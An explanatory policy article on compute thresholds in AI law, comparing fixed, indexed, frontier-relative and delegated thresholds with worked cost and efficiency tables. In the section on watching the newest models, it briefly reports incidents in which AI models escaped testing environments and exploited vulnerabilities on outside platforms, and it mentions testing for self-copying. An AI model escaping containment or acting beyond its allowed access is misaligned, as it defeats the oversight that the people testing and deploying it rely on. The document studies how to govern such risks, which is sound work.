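# Indexed, frontier-relative and self-updating compute thresholds for AI

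## What is a compute threshold, and why does a fixed one go out of date?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which the developer of an AI model takes on additional duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have chosen 10^26. Lawmakers wanted to cover the most capable general-purpose models without imposing paperwork on other developers. They had no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, so they used the amount of computation used to make it.

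According to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first such threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the EU had adopted its own threshold. The thresholds now in law are fixed, meaning that each stays the same until someone amends it. Meanwhile, developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of a given amount of computation, and they keep buying more computation. This is why people have proposed thresholds that change over time.

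### Counting operations

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text, split into words or pieces of words (tokens), and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Most AI training uses floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. The American laws also count integer operations.

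Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. People who work with these laws sometimes confuse the two measures. For example, the law firm ZwillGen, in a summary of South Korea's rules, gives the threshold in operations per second.

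For most language models a rule of thumb gives a good estimate before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, close to the size of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. That is well over the European threshold and about a third of the American one. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those the formula counts only the active parameters.

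One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that a single Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or some 4,000 chips for three months, and 10^26 take ten times as many chip-weeks. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so a developer would need more chips or more time. This method is useful because a company that rents out the chips can apply it without seeing the model's design or data.

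Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they think the choice of method matters little when the largest runs grow several-fold a year. Which stages of training count matters more. They would count only pre-training, the main run, partly because later stages usually added only about 1% to the total. Lawmakers chose wider definitions. A recital of the EU Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (amended text from the New York State Senate) both include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 1% figure dates from 2024, and developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning. The wider definitions therefore make more difference now, and a developer near the threshold has to add those stages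 to the formula's result.

### A cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler reason that more training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each link is loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They defend using it because it is convenient. A developer can calculate it at little expense, an outsider can check it, and it rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold doesn't cover universities and small firms.

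Training compute can also be estimated before training begins. A developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run has already worked out how much computation the money will buy, but can't test what the model can do until there is a model to test. A law that relies on compute can therefore impose duties during training, such as protecting the model's parameters against theft. California's SB 53 requires the state agency that recommends changes to the law's definitions to consider how well a developer can tell, before training begins, whether the law will cover it.

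Crossing the threshold should therefore have modest consequences. Heim and Koessler want it to be an initial filter that selects models for notification, testing and risk assessment, and they want the results of the testing and assessment to determine which safeguards a developer needs. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks it creates but doesn't use the number of users to determine what those risks are. The AI Act is fairly close to this approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks, but the provider can argue that the presumption is wrong in its case.

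Some mistakes are acceptable in a filter of this kind, but missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses time and money on tests and reports. A dangerous model below the threshold may get no official scrutiny unless the authority has another way to reach it. The Commission does, since it can designate a model on other grounds, including its number of users.

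### The thresholds in late 2026

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated this October. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

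In the United States, the thresholds are in state law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's act uses almost the same definition but takes effect a year later. Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first to require independent safety audits. Those audits do not begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which treats the three acts as a de facto national standard.

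South Korea's compute threshold comes from the decree that implements its AI Basic Act (Cooley, 2026). The Act and the decree both took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. A system must also meet other conditions, one of which is that it represents the state of the art (ZwillGen).

| Law | Threshold in operations | In force | Main duties above the threshold |
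|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 (as adopted in 2024) | Yes | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Yes | Publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue over $500 million also publish and follow a safety framework |
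| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, plus other conditions | Yes | Manage risks over the system's life cycle, protect users |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | From 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | From 1 January 2027, in part from 2028 | Disclose safety practices, report incidents; large developers also undergo outside audits |

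### Two drifts

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold at the amount of compute where worrying capabilities seem to begin in current models. Researchers then improve the design of models and the procedures for training them, so a developer needs less compute to reach the same level of performance. This is usually called algorithmic progress. After enough of it, a model with the worrying capabilities falls below the threshold. The threshold is then under-inclusive, meaning that it misses models the law was meant to cover. California's legislature anticipated this in SB 53, where it found that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

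Improvements made after pre-training also cause a fixed threshold to go out of date. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while using little compute themselves. They suggest that regulators could allow for future gains by setting the threshold about a factor of ten lower than they otherwise would. A lower threshold stays useful for longer, but algorithmic progress eventually makes it out of date too.

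A fixed threshold also goes out of date because AI companies have greatly increased their training budgets, and each dollar buys more computation every year as chips improve. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the computation for a 10^26 run cost about $70 million, on what they call optimistic assumptions, and cited evidence that the computation available per dollar doubles roughly every two years. More and more developers can therefore afford to cross a threshold that once only the richest could reach. A law written for a handful of companies ends up covering many more, many of them far behind the leaders, and in that sense the threshold becomes over-inclusive. The revenue test in SB 53 partly offsets this, because the heaviest duties fall only on large companies, but a small developer above 10^26 still has to publish reports and disclose incidents.

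The second drift is not clearly a fault. Cheaper chips don't make a 10^26 model safer, so if models of that size are dangerous, having more of them adds to the danger. Heim and Koessler accept that raising the threshold merely to spare their developers means living with more risk. The threshold is over-inclusive only if the law was meant to target the leading developers, or if models of that size turn out to be less harmful than lawmakers feared. Heim and Koessler think the latter could well happen as evidence accumulates and society gets better at defending itself.

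Both drifts can happen at once. Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, when a model needs about that much compute to give expert help with chemical weapons and only two or three companies can pay for such a run. Some years later, algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed for such help to 10^25 operations, chips cost a quarter as much, and the leading companies train at 10^28.

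Now a start-up spends about $5 million on a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, using the latest methods and a broad collection of scientific text. Its model can help with chemical weapons, but the law doesn't apply to it. Another company spends about $26 million on 1.5 × 10^26 operations, mostly to train on recorded telephone calls, and gets a versatile voice assistant that knows almost no chemistry. That company has to file reports, even though it used less than a fiftieth of the compute of the leading models. The law was meant to cover models like the start-up's, not the voice assistant. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because the start-up used less compute, so any threshold low enough to cover its model would also cover the voice assistant.

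### Fixed values and dynamic values

Heim and Koessler describe two ways to keep a threshold current. A law can set a fixed value and have a regulator update it, as Executive Order 14110 did with the Secretary of Commerce and the AI Act does with the Commission. Or it can set a dynamic value that changes by rule. Their examples are a threshold equal to the compute of the largest model at any given time and a threshold one order of magnitude below that. A regulator can consider factors that a formula leaves out, such as new evidence about what models can do, but may act late or not at all. A rule updates the threshold on time, but only in response to the quantity its drafters picked, so Heim and Koessler would let regulators adjust even a dynamic threshold.

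Two of the four main designs currently proposed are dynamic. An indexed threshold changes at set dates according to a published measurement, here of algorithmic progress. A frontier-relative threshold is a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run known at the time. In the invented case, indexing would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, because the compute needed for the dangerous capability has fallen tenfold. A frontier-relative rule set at one tenth of the largest run would raise it to 10^27.

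The third design is delegated revision, in which an agency or commission changes the threshold using power delegated by the legislature. It could raise the threshold, lower it or leave it unchanged. The fourth design combines the threshold with capability tests. Models above the threshold are tested, and the results determine which duties apply. Of the four designs, only this one could distinguish the start-up from the voice company, provided that the testing threshold was low enough to cover both and the tests could reliably detect the capability in question.

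## Should a threshold fall as efficiency improves or rise with the largest models?

The answer depends on what the threshold is for. A legislature that wants to cover every model above some level of capability has to lower the threshold as developers learn to reach that level with less compute. If it wants to watch the newest models, or to keep the number of regulated companies manageable, it has to raise the threshold as the leading companies train larger models. When President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold in 2023, one number could serve all these aims because no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 became the first to cross it in February 2025, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. As more models follow, lawmakers will have to decide which aim matters most.

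### How quickly the two rules diverge

Suppose two countries adopt a threshold of 10^26 operations at a time when the world's largest training run uses 10^27. Each year, researchers cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three, and the largest run grows by a factor of 4.5. One country has a falling rule, which divides the threshold by three each year. The other has a rising rule, which keeps it at one tenth of the largest run.

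| Years since adoption | Falling rule | Rising rule | Largest run | Rising ÷ falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^28 | about 180 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^27 | 9.1 × 10^28 | about 2,500 |

The falling rule covers every model that the rising rule covers, so the countries disagree only about models between the two thresholds. In the third year, a start-up trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations. Its methods are 27 times as efficient as those of the first year, so the model performs about as well as one that took 1.35 × 10^26 operations then. Both countries would have regulated that earlier model, but only the country with the falling rule regulates the start-up's model.

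Another company uses 10^27 operations, as many as the largest run in the first year. Its model is far more capable than any model that existed when the two countries passed their laws. The rising rule still doesn't cover it, because the leaders now use about 90 times as much compute.

The falling rule has a different drawback, which is that it could come to cover small developers. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 cost estimates, a training run large enough to cross the falling threshold after three years would cost about $900,000, which many small firms and some university laboratories could pay. Crossing the rising threshold would cost about $2.3 billion.

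### Covering a fixed level of capability

If lawmakers want to cover every model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, their threshold has to fall as fast as algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to train such a model.

This argument is strongest when the law forbids training above the threshold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an international agreement under which governments would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and check on one another. The ban works only if nobody can train a catastrophically dangerous model below the threshold. Once somebody can, Barnett writes, governments must lower the threshold. They would also have to monitor smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise says that as algorithms and chips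 improve, inspectors have to cover more hardware to detect training to a given level of capability.

The argument for lowering the threshold as efficiency improves assumes that a model with a given capability stays equally dangerous, which Heim and Koessler doubt. Software companies might use AI models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and hospitals, banks and governments might get better at coping with attacks. The same model would then become less dangerous over time, and the threshold could fall more slowly than efficiency improves, stay the same or rise. Heim and Koessler conclude that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold has to fall.

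That limit holds only if the world does not become more dangerous for a given level of capability. Heim and Koessler mention that malicious actors could become more numerous, more able or more willing to use AI. In that case the same capability would do more harm, and the threshold might have to fall faster than efficiency improves.

Another assumption is that all developers share equally in algorithmic progress, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that efficiency gains depended on scale. Developers who kept increasing their compute along with the frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those who built smaller models improved at a rate much closer to that of hardware. If a start-up's methods improve only as fast as chips do, doubling in efficiency every two years, then three years of progress justify lowering a threshold of 10^26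 to about 3.5 × 10^25. A rule that divides the threshold by three each year would by then have set it almost ten times lower than that, and would cover many models well short of the capability that worried the lawmakers.

The rate of progress is also uncertain, with Barnett citing estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the falling threshold would reach 4.6 × 10^20 operations after three years, which a single Nvidia A100 chip can perform in about two and a half weeks at its rated speed. No agency could supervise training runs that small. Barnett accepts that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. For this reason, the agreement would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Without such restrictions, lowering the threshold would only delay the point at which governing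 AI through compute becomes infeasible.

### Watching the newest models

Regulators know least about models larger than any before them. Heim and Koessler divide models into those above, at and below the current frontier, and consider those above it the most important to cover, because they may have dangerous capabilities that nobody predicted. Once developers and regulators have tested models of a given size and found little risk, they can turn their attention to larger ones. Heim and Koessler therefore expect a precautionary threshold to rise as understanding improves.

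Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from late 2024, describes how a threshold could rise with the largest models. Leading models tend to arrive in waves of similar size and ability, so a regulator can put the threshold between the current wave and the next. Developers then test every model above it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or copying itself. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the regulator raises the threshold and waits for the next wave.

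A rule that ties the threshold to the largest run leaves out this condition, since it raises the threshold regardless of the test results. If the newest models do turn out to give real help with biological weapons, the regulator has a reason to keep watching models of that size, including those that other developers train later with weaker safeguards. The Transformer article covers only the first appearance of a dangerous capability and leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall in the long run.

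It is also harder now than in 2024 to assume that test results will be reassuring. A November press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. If current frontier models already cause such incidents, a regulator has little reason to stop watching them when larger models appear.

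The largest models are also probably not always the least understood. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo noted reports that larger pre-training runs were bringing disappointing returns, while "reasoning" systems, which do more computation when they answer a question, kept improving. Caputo expected that if this continued, more companies would produce frontier models, by more varied methods, and regulators could no longer rely on watching a few large companies.

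Training runs have kept growing since then. The leading models now use roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so size still helps identify the leading companies. But a medium-sized model trained in a new way may be harder to predict than a very large one trained in the usual way, and a frontier-relative threshold won't flag it.

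### Limiting the number of regulated companies

Companies pay to comply, and the regulator pays staff to read and check their reports. If the threshold stays fixed, both costs grow as more developers cross it. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 will by 2030. If lawmakers meant to regulate only a handful of models, they have to raise the threshold.

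The dispute reached Washington this autumn. Anthropic had drafted a federal safety bill that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. According to EconoTimes, that threshold is about 100 times below the compute of the leading models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, replied that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he added that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms, so the rules might strengthen the companies they target.

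Sacks is probably right that a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations would cover more and more start-ups. On Heim and Koessler's figures, a training run of that size cost about $7 million in 2024 and would cost about half as much now. But being far behind the frontier doesn't make a model safe. If efficiency has improved threefold a year, a model trained today with 10^25 operations performs about as well as one that took 9 × 10^25 two years ago, when that would have been among the largest in the world. Congress would then have to decide whether the largest models of 2024 were dangerous enough to regulate. Someone who thinks they were has little reason to exempt similar models now because the leading developers have built more capable ones.

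Heim and Koessler describe a dilemma. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, because dangerous capabilities need less compute. It is also a reason to raise it, because those capabilities come within reach of start-ups and academics, who are least able to handle the paperwork. But better algorithms don't make 10^26 operations cheaper, so they make small developers subject to a fixed threshold only indirectly, by making a run of that size more worth paying for. Many more small developers are covered if the legislature lowers the threshold to keep up with algorithmic progress.

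Cheaper hardware directly brings small developers within a threshold's scope, but it doesn't change the risk from each model. The EU's AI Act still lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the developments that may call for a new threshold. Heim and Koessler find this ambiguous and suspect a misunderstanding.

Lawmakers can also limit the number of regulated companies without changing the compute threshold. While SB 53 was before the California State Assembly, a committee added a $100 million annual revenue threshold to the definition of a large developer to avoid over-burdening small start-ups. Legislators raised the figure to $500 million in response to opponents, according to a later Assembly analysis. A revenue test exempts small companies more precisely than a higher compute threshold does, but it also exempts small companies whose models are dangerous.

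Maldonado wants a legal definition that follows changes in capability and efficiency but still covers relatively few models. A definition can do both as long as few developers can build dangerous models. If many can, lawmakers will have to give up one of these goals.

### Separate thresholds for separate duties

One compromise is to set different thresholds for different rules. Reporting duties mainly keep the government informed about new models, so their threshold could rise with the frontier. Bans and security requirements are meant to prevent particular harms, so their threshold could fall as models need less compute to reach a given capability. Barnett draws a similar distinction, saying that comprehensive monitoring of training suits governments that need high assurance but may not suit a system based mainly on legal liability or on companies reporting the results of their own safety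 policies.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) outlines how the reporting half might work. Every three months, the regulator would record the size of the largest model so far. Any model trained in the next three months that was at least a tenth of that size would be subject to additional reporting or transparency duties.

In the earlier example, though, this compromise would apply the security requirements to far more developers than the reporting requirement, even though security is the heavier duty and many of their models would turn out to be harmless. In the third year, only developers above 9.1 × 10^27 operations would have to report, while everyone above 3.7 × 10^24 would have to meet the security requirements. A start-up that spent $1 million on training would have to protect its model against sophisticated thieves but wouldn't have to tell the government that the model existed,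 so the regulator would have no list of the companies it was supposed to inspect.

The compromise works better if the lower threshold triggers only a short notification and some inexpensive tests. Developers whose models show dangerous capabilities would then take on the security duties, and those above the rising threshold would file fuller reports because their models are new. This arrangement depends on how well the tests work. People who want few companies regulated may reject it because it still puts some burden on small developers.

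The two-tier laws now in force divide developers differently. SB 53 starts both tiers at 10^26 operations and separates them by revenue. According to the National Law Review, the heavier duties include sending the state a catastrophic risk assessment, by default every three months. A developer with $400 million in revenue has only the lighter duties even if its model is dangerous, and a developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train has none, however capable the model is.

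California may soon have to decide which of its duties on AI developers should depend on a model's capability. In November the Governor published recommendations for mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, for state power to order an emergency shutdown, and for a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The current law mostly requires companies to publish and report. Under the recommendations, covering a harmless model would cost its developer much more than it does now, and the state couldn't use its new powers on a dangerous model left out of the rules.

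### The case for abandoning compute thresholds

Some critics think compute thresholds fail whichever way they move. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter article, argues that raising the threshold with the frontier would leave only the largest companies regulated, though they already test their models extensively and smaller developers would soon match their capabilities with less compute. It also argues that keeping the threshold at 10^26 would eventually put much of the industry under government oversight, at great cost and without evidence of serious harm so far. The article doesn't consider a falling threshold, but its objection about cost would apply even more strongly there.

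Hyperdimensional also objects that a compute threshold gives AI companies another reason to reduce compute, an expense they already want to cut. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow even though American banking law imposes stricter rules on larger ones. As evidence of how fast AI companies can reduce compute, the article cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one eighteenth of the parameters. The lower parameter count doesn't show that training used less compute, since a developer can use just as much by training a small model on more text. Heim and Koessler add that using less compute with the same methods generally makes a model less capable, so a company that stays below the threshold in this way also reduces the risk.

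A deeper objection is that training compute may be a poor guide to risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) and get similar capabilities for much less compute. They can also let a model do more computation each time it answers.

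*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computation during use could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. If that computation counted toward the threshold, whether the law applied would depend on how people used the model. The paper instead suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one. It also says the problem may be limited, because an older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation. Moving the threshold at the right speed would not solve this problem, so it counts against indexed and frontier-relative thresholds as much as against fixed ones.

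Defenders reply that a law still needs an easy way to decide which models to examine. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this as its main reason for using compute. Transformer argues that without such a filter, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model. That would mean thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and many start-ups couldn't afford them. The number of users and a model's effects on society are worse filters, because nobody can measure them until after release. To deal with distillation and reasoning models, a law could also cover any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold, though Transformer admits that this is "a bit of a fudge".

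The reply is convincing for the leading models but less so for those that follow. Transformer concedes that a compute filter would miss some dangerous models and considers this acceptable. That was reasonable in 2024, when few developers could get near the frontier. But if the threshold keeps rising, the filter misses more dangerous models every year, because more developers can train a capable model below it.

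The critics also concede more than the title of the Hyperdimensional article suggests. Hyperdimensional would still allow reporting requirements for models at the frontier of compute, alongside voluntary standards and better use of existing law. Maldonado would have Congress direct a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write and regularly update a definition based on capabilities. Such a definition could cover a distilled model that a compute threshold misses, but a developer couldn't use it alone to decide, before training starts, whether to protect a model. The developer would also need a forecast of the model's capabilities, and training compute is one of the main inputs to such a forecast.

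## How would a threshold that falls on a schedule work?

A legislature that wants its threshold to follow a fixed level of capability downward can write the adjustment into the law as a division:

new threshold = starting threshold ÷ efficiency gain since the base date

The efficiency gain is the compute that developers needed for a chosen capability on the base date, divided by the compute they need for it now. If they needed 10^26 operations then and need 2 × 10^25 now, the gain is 5, and a threshold that began at 10^26 falls to 2 × 10^25.

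None of the laws described above contains such a formula, though *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called for thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated". An invented clause shows what a drafter would have to settle:

> On 1 January each year, the threshold becomes 10^26 operations divided by the efficiency gain since 1 January 2027. The agency certifies the gain by the preceding 1 October and rounds the threshold to three significant figures. The threshold may not fall by more than half in one year, or below 10^24 operations.

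### The choices in the clause

The date from which a clause starts counting efficiency gains can change the threshold more than tenfold. If the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved every eight months since the executive order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, a threshold that counts gains from that date would start at 3.7 × 10^24 in January 2027, rather than 10^26. A legislature may want to start the count in 2027, but it should understand that this ignores three years of progress.

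The reference capability is harder to choose, because the original number wasn't tied to one. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, points out that the Biden administration chose 10^26 because it was above every publicly known model. Nobody had found a particular hazard at that level. Indexing that number would therefore preserve a level of capability that may or may not be dangerous. A drafter could instead choose a dangerous capability, such as giving useful help with biological weapons, and start from the compute at which it first appeared. A combined score on many tests is easier to track, but it may improve at a different rate from the dangerous capability.

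One candidate for the index is the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which groups models by estimated capability and looks for later models that reached the same level with less compute. The measured efficiency gain depends heavily on the choice of comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network. A factor of 352 of that gain comes from switching to an early version of the transformer, the design behind current language models, and an index that starts from transformers leaves that factor out. Whether any index is reliable enough for a law is a separate question.

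If the threshold should halve every eight months but is updated yearly, it is right on 1 January and 2.8 times too high by the end of December. Quarterly updates would keep it within a factor of 1.3, but developers would have to follow four changes a year. The notice period adds to the error. If the agency sets the year's threshold using a figure from the previous October, that figure is 15 months old by the end of the year and the threshold is about 3.7 times too high, unless the agency projects the figure forward. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators could instead adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best, leaving a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

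Rounding can make the threshold fall unevenly. If the agency rounded to the nearest power of ten, the threshold would stay at 10^26 at the first update, drop to 10^25 at the second and stay there at the third. The agency should calculate each new figure from the original 10^26, so that rounding errors don't build up.

The maximum step protects developers against a faulty index or a sudden discovery, but the law must specify what happens to any reduction beyond that maximum. If the excess carries over, the threshold keeps falling for a time after progress has stopped. If it lapses, the threshold stays too high until someone amends the law.

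A floor on the threshold spares hobbyists and limits the number of training runs the agency has to supervise. But once the threshold reaches the floor, further progress lets developers build models with the reference capability using too little compute to be covered by the law.

The invented clause does not address models that already exist. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. If the threshold later fell below that number, it would cover the model even though only fine-tuning could have made it more capable since its release. A lower threshold should probably apply only to models whose training begins after it takes effect.

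Somebody also has to certify the efficiency figure. Developers know the most about their own efficiency, but they have an interest in which figure is chosen. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, deals with a similar problem. It would require companies to spend minimum shares of their compute on serving customers and on published safety research, and the government would adjust those shares according to measured capabilities. To make the measurements harder to game, they would include private tests, and auditors would see evaluations of unreleased models. An agency that certified efficiency gains would need the same access, and would also need to know each model's training compute.

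### Three years from 10^26

The table assumes that the compute needed for the reference capability halves every eight months and that the agency projects its October figure forward to January.

| January | Threshold without a maximum step | Threshold falling by at most half a year | Cost of a run at the threshold without a maximum step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^26 | 10^26 | $25–58 million |
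| 2028 | 3.54 × 10^25 | 5.00 × 10^25 | $6–15 million |
| 2029 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 2.50 × 10^25 | $1.5–3.7 million |
| 2030 | 4.42 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^25 | $0.4–0.9 million |

By 2030, the maximum step has left the threshold a year behind the falling compute requirement for the reference capability. A developer could train a model with 10^25 operations, more than twice what that capability then requires, without being covered by the law.

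These cost estimates are rough. The lower ones extrapolate from Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a 10^26 run in 2024, and the higher ones from Scharre's estimate of $155 million. Both assume that computation per dollar keeps doubling about every two years. For comparison, Scharre reports that the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion cost $600,000 to train. A start-up with modest funding could therefore afford a run at the 2030 threshold. So could a university group with a large grant, if it could rent about 570 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months. With the maximum step, a run at the threshold would cost about $1.1 million to $2.7 million, which many start-ups could still afford.

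### Fixed in advance or driven by measurement

The law could halve the threshold every eight months without using the agency's figure. Developers would know in 2027 what the threshold would be in 2030, and nobody could delay or manipulate the updates. But the legislature would be guessing the rate of progress. Scharre used a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 13 months. Over three years, that interval implies efficiency gains between about 110-fold and 7-fold. The correct threshold in January 2030 could therefore lie between 9 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25, but the schedule would set it at 4.42 × 10^24 whatever the actual rate of progress.

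If progress stalled in 2027, the schedule would by 2030 cover models trained with less than a twentieth of the compute that the reference capability requires. If progress sped up, the schedule would miss models that have the capability. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. (This is far below the factor of 352 mentioned earlier, partly because the advantage of transformers grows with scale.)

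A measured threshold would reflect such a jump at the next update, although if it could fall by no more than half each year, the change would be spread over three years. If progress stalled, the threshold would stay where it was. But an index built on public information can miss progress. Scharre noted in 2024 that some leading laboratories had begun to withhold details of their most advanced models. If all leading laboratories did so, the index might stay the same while their efficiency improved.

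A drafter could combine the two methods by letting the threshold fall on a fixed schedule unless the agency certifies a different figure. The threshold would then keep falling even if a report was late or the data were disputed, whereas either problem would freeze it under a purely measured rule.

### What has been proposed

The actual proposals are looser than this formula. One early idea for the 2023 executive order was to adjust the reporting threshold for each developer's efficiency. A company using standard methods would report training runs above 10^26 operations. A company whose methods were five times as efficient would report runs above 2 × 10^25, because it could reach the same capability with a fifth of the compute.

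This would spare developers who don't have the new methods, unlike a general reduction in the threshold. But it would take a lot of work for a rule that only decides who files a report, because the government would have to define the standard methods, update the definition as better ones spread, and check each company's estimate of its own advantage.

If the trends of 2024 continued, by 2028 a developer would need only 10^24 operations, costing less than $1 million, to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. Scharre saw reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it, but didn't propose a schedule.

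Scharre also gave a reason to keep the threshold fixed. In the report's projections, the leading models would reach about 10^28 operations by the late 2020s, and developers would need roughly another five years of algorithmic progress to match them with 10^26. A fixed threshold would therefore keep covering the strongest models for some time. It would also affect few developers, since a 10^26 run would still cost about $30 million in 2029. Scharre expected the first 10^26 run in early 2024, about a year before Grok 3, so the projections were somewhat fast.

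Draft treaties provide most clearly for a threshold that falls. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10^24 operations and require states to regulate those above 10^21. The parties would review the ban's threshold at least once a year, on the understanding that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. A new international agency would adjust both thresholds, and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

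Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a more detailed agreement to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and inspectors would monitor the run. An international technical body would test the resulting models to see whether the thresholds needed to change. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A conference would review the whole agreement every three years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same numbers.

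Neither treaty contains a formula for lowering its threshold. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could veto any change, so if they disagreed, the old threshold would stay in place while algorithms improved. An indexed threshold would instead fall unless both countries agreed to stop it.

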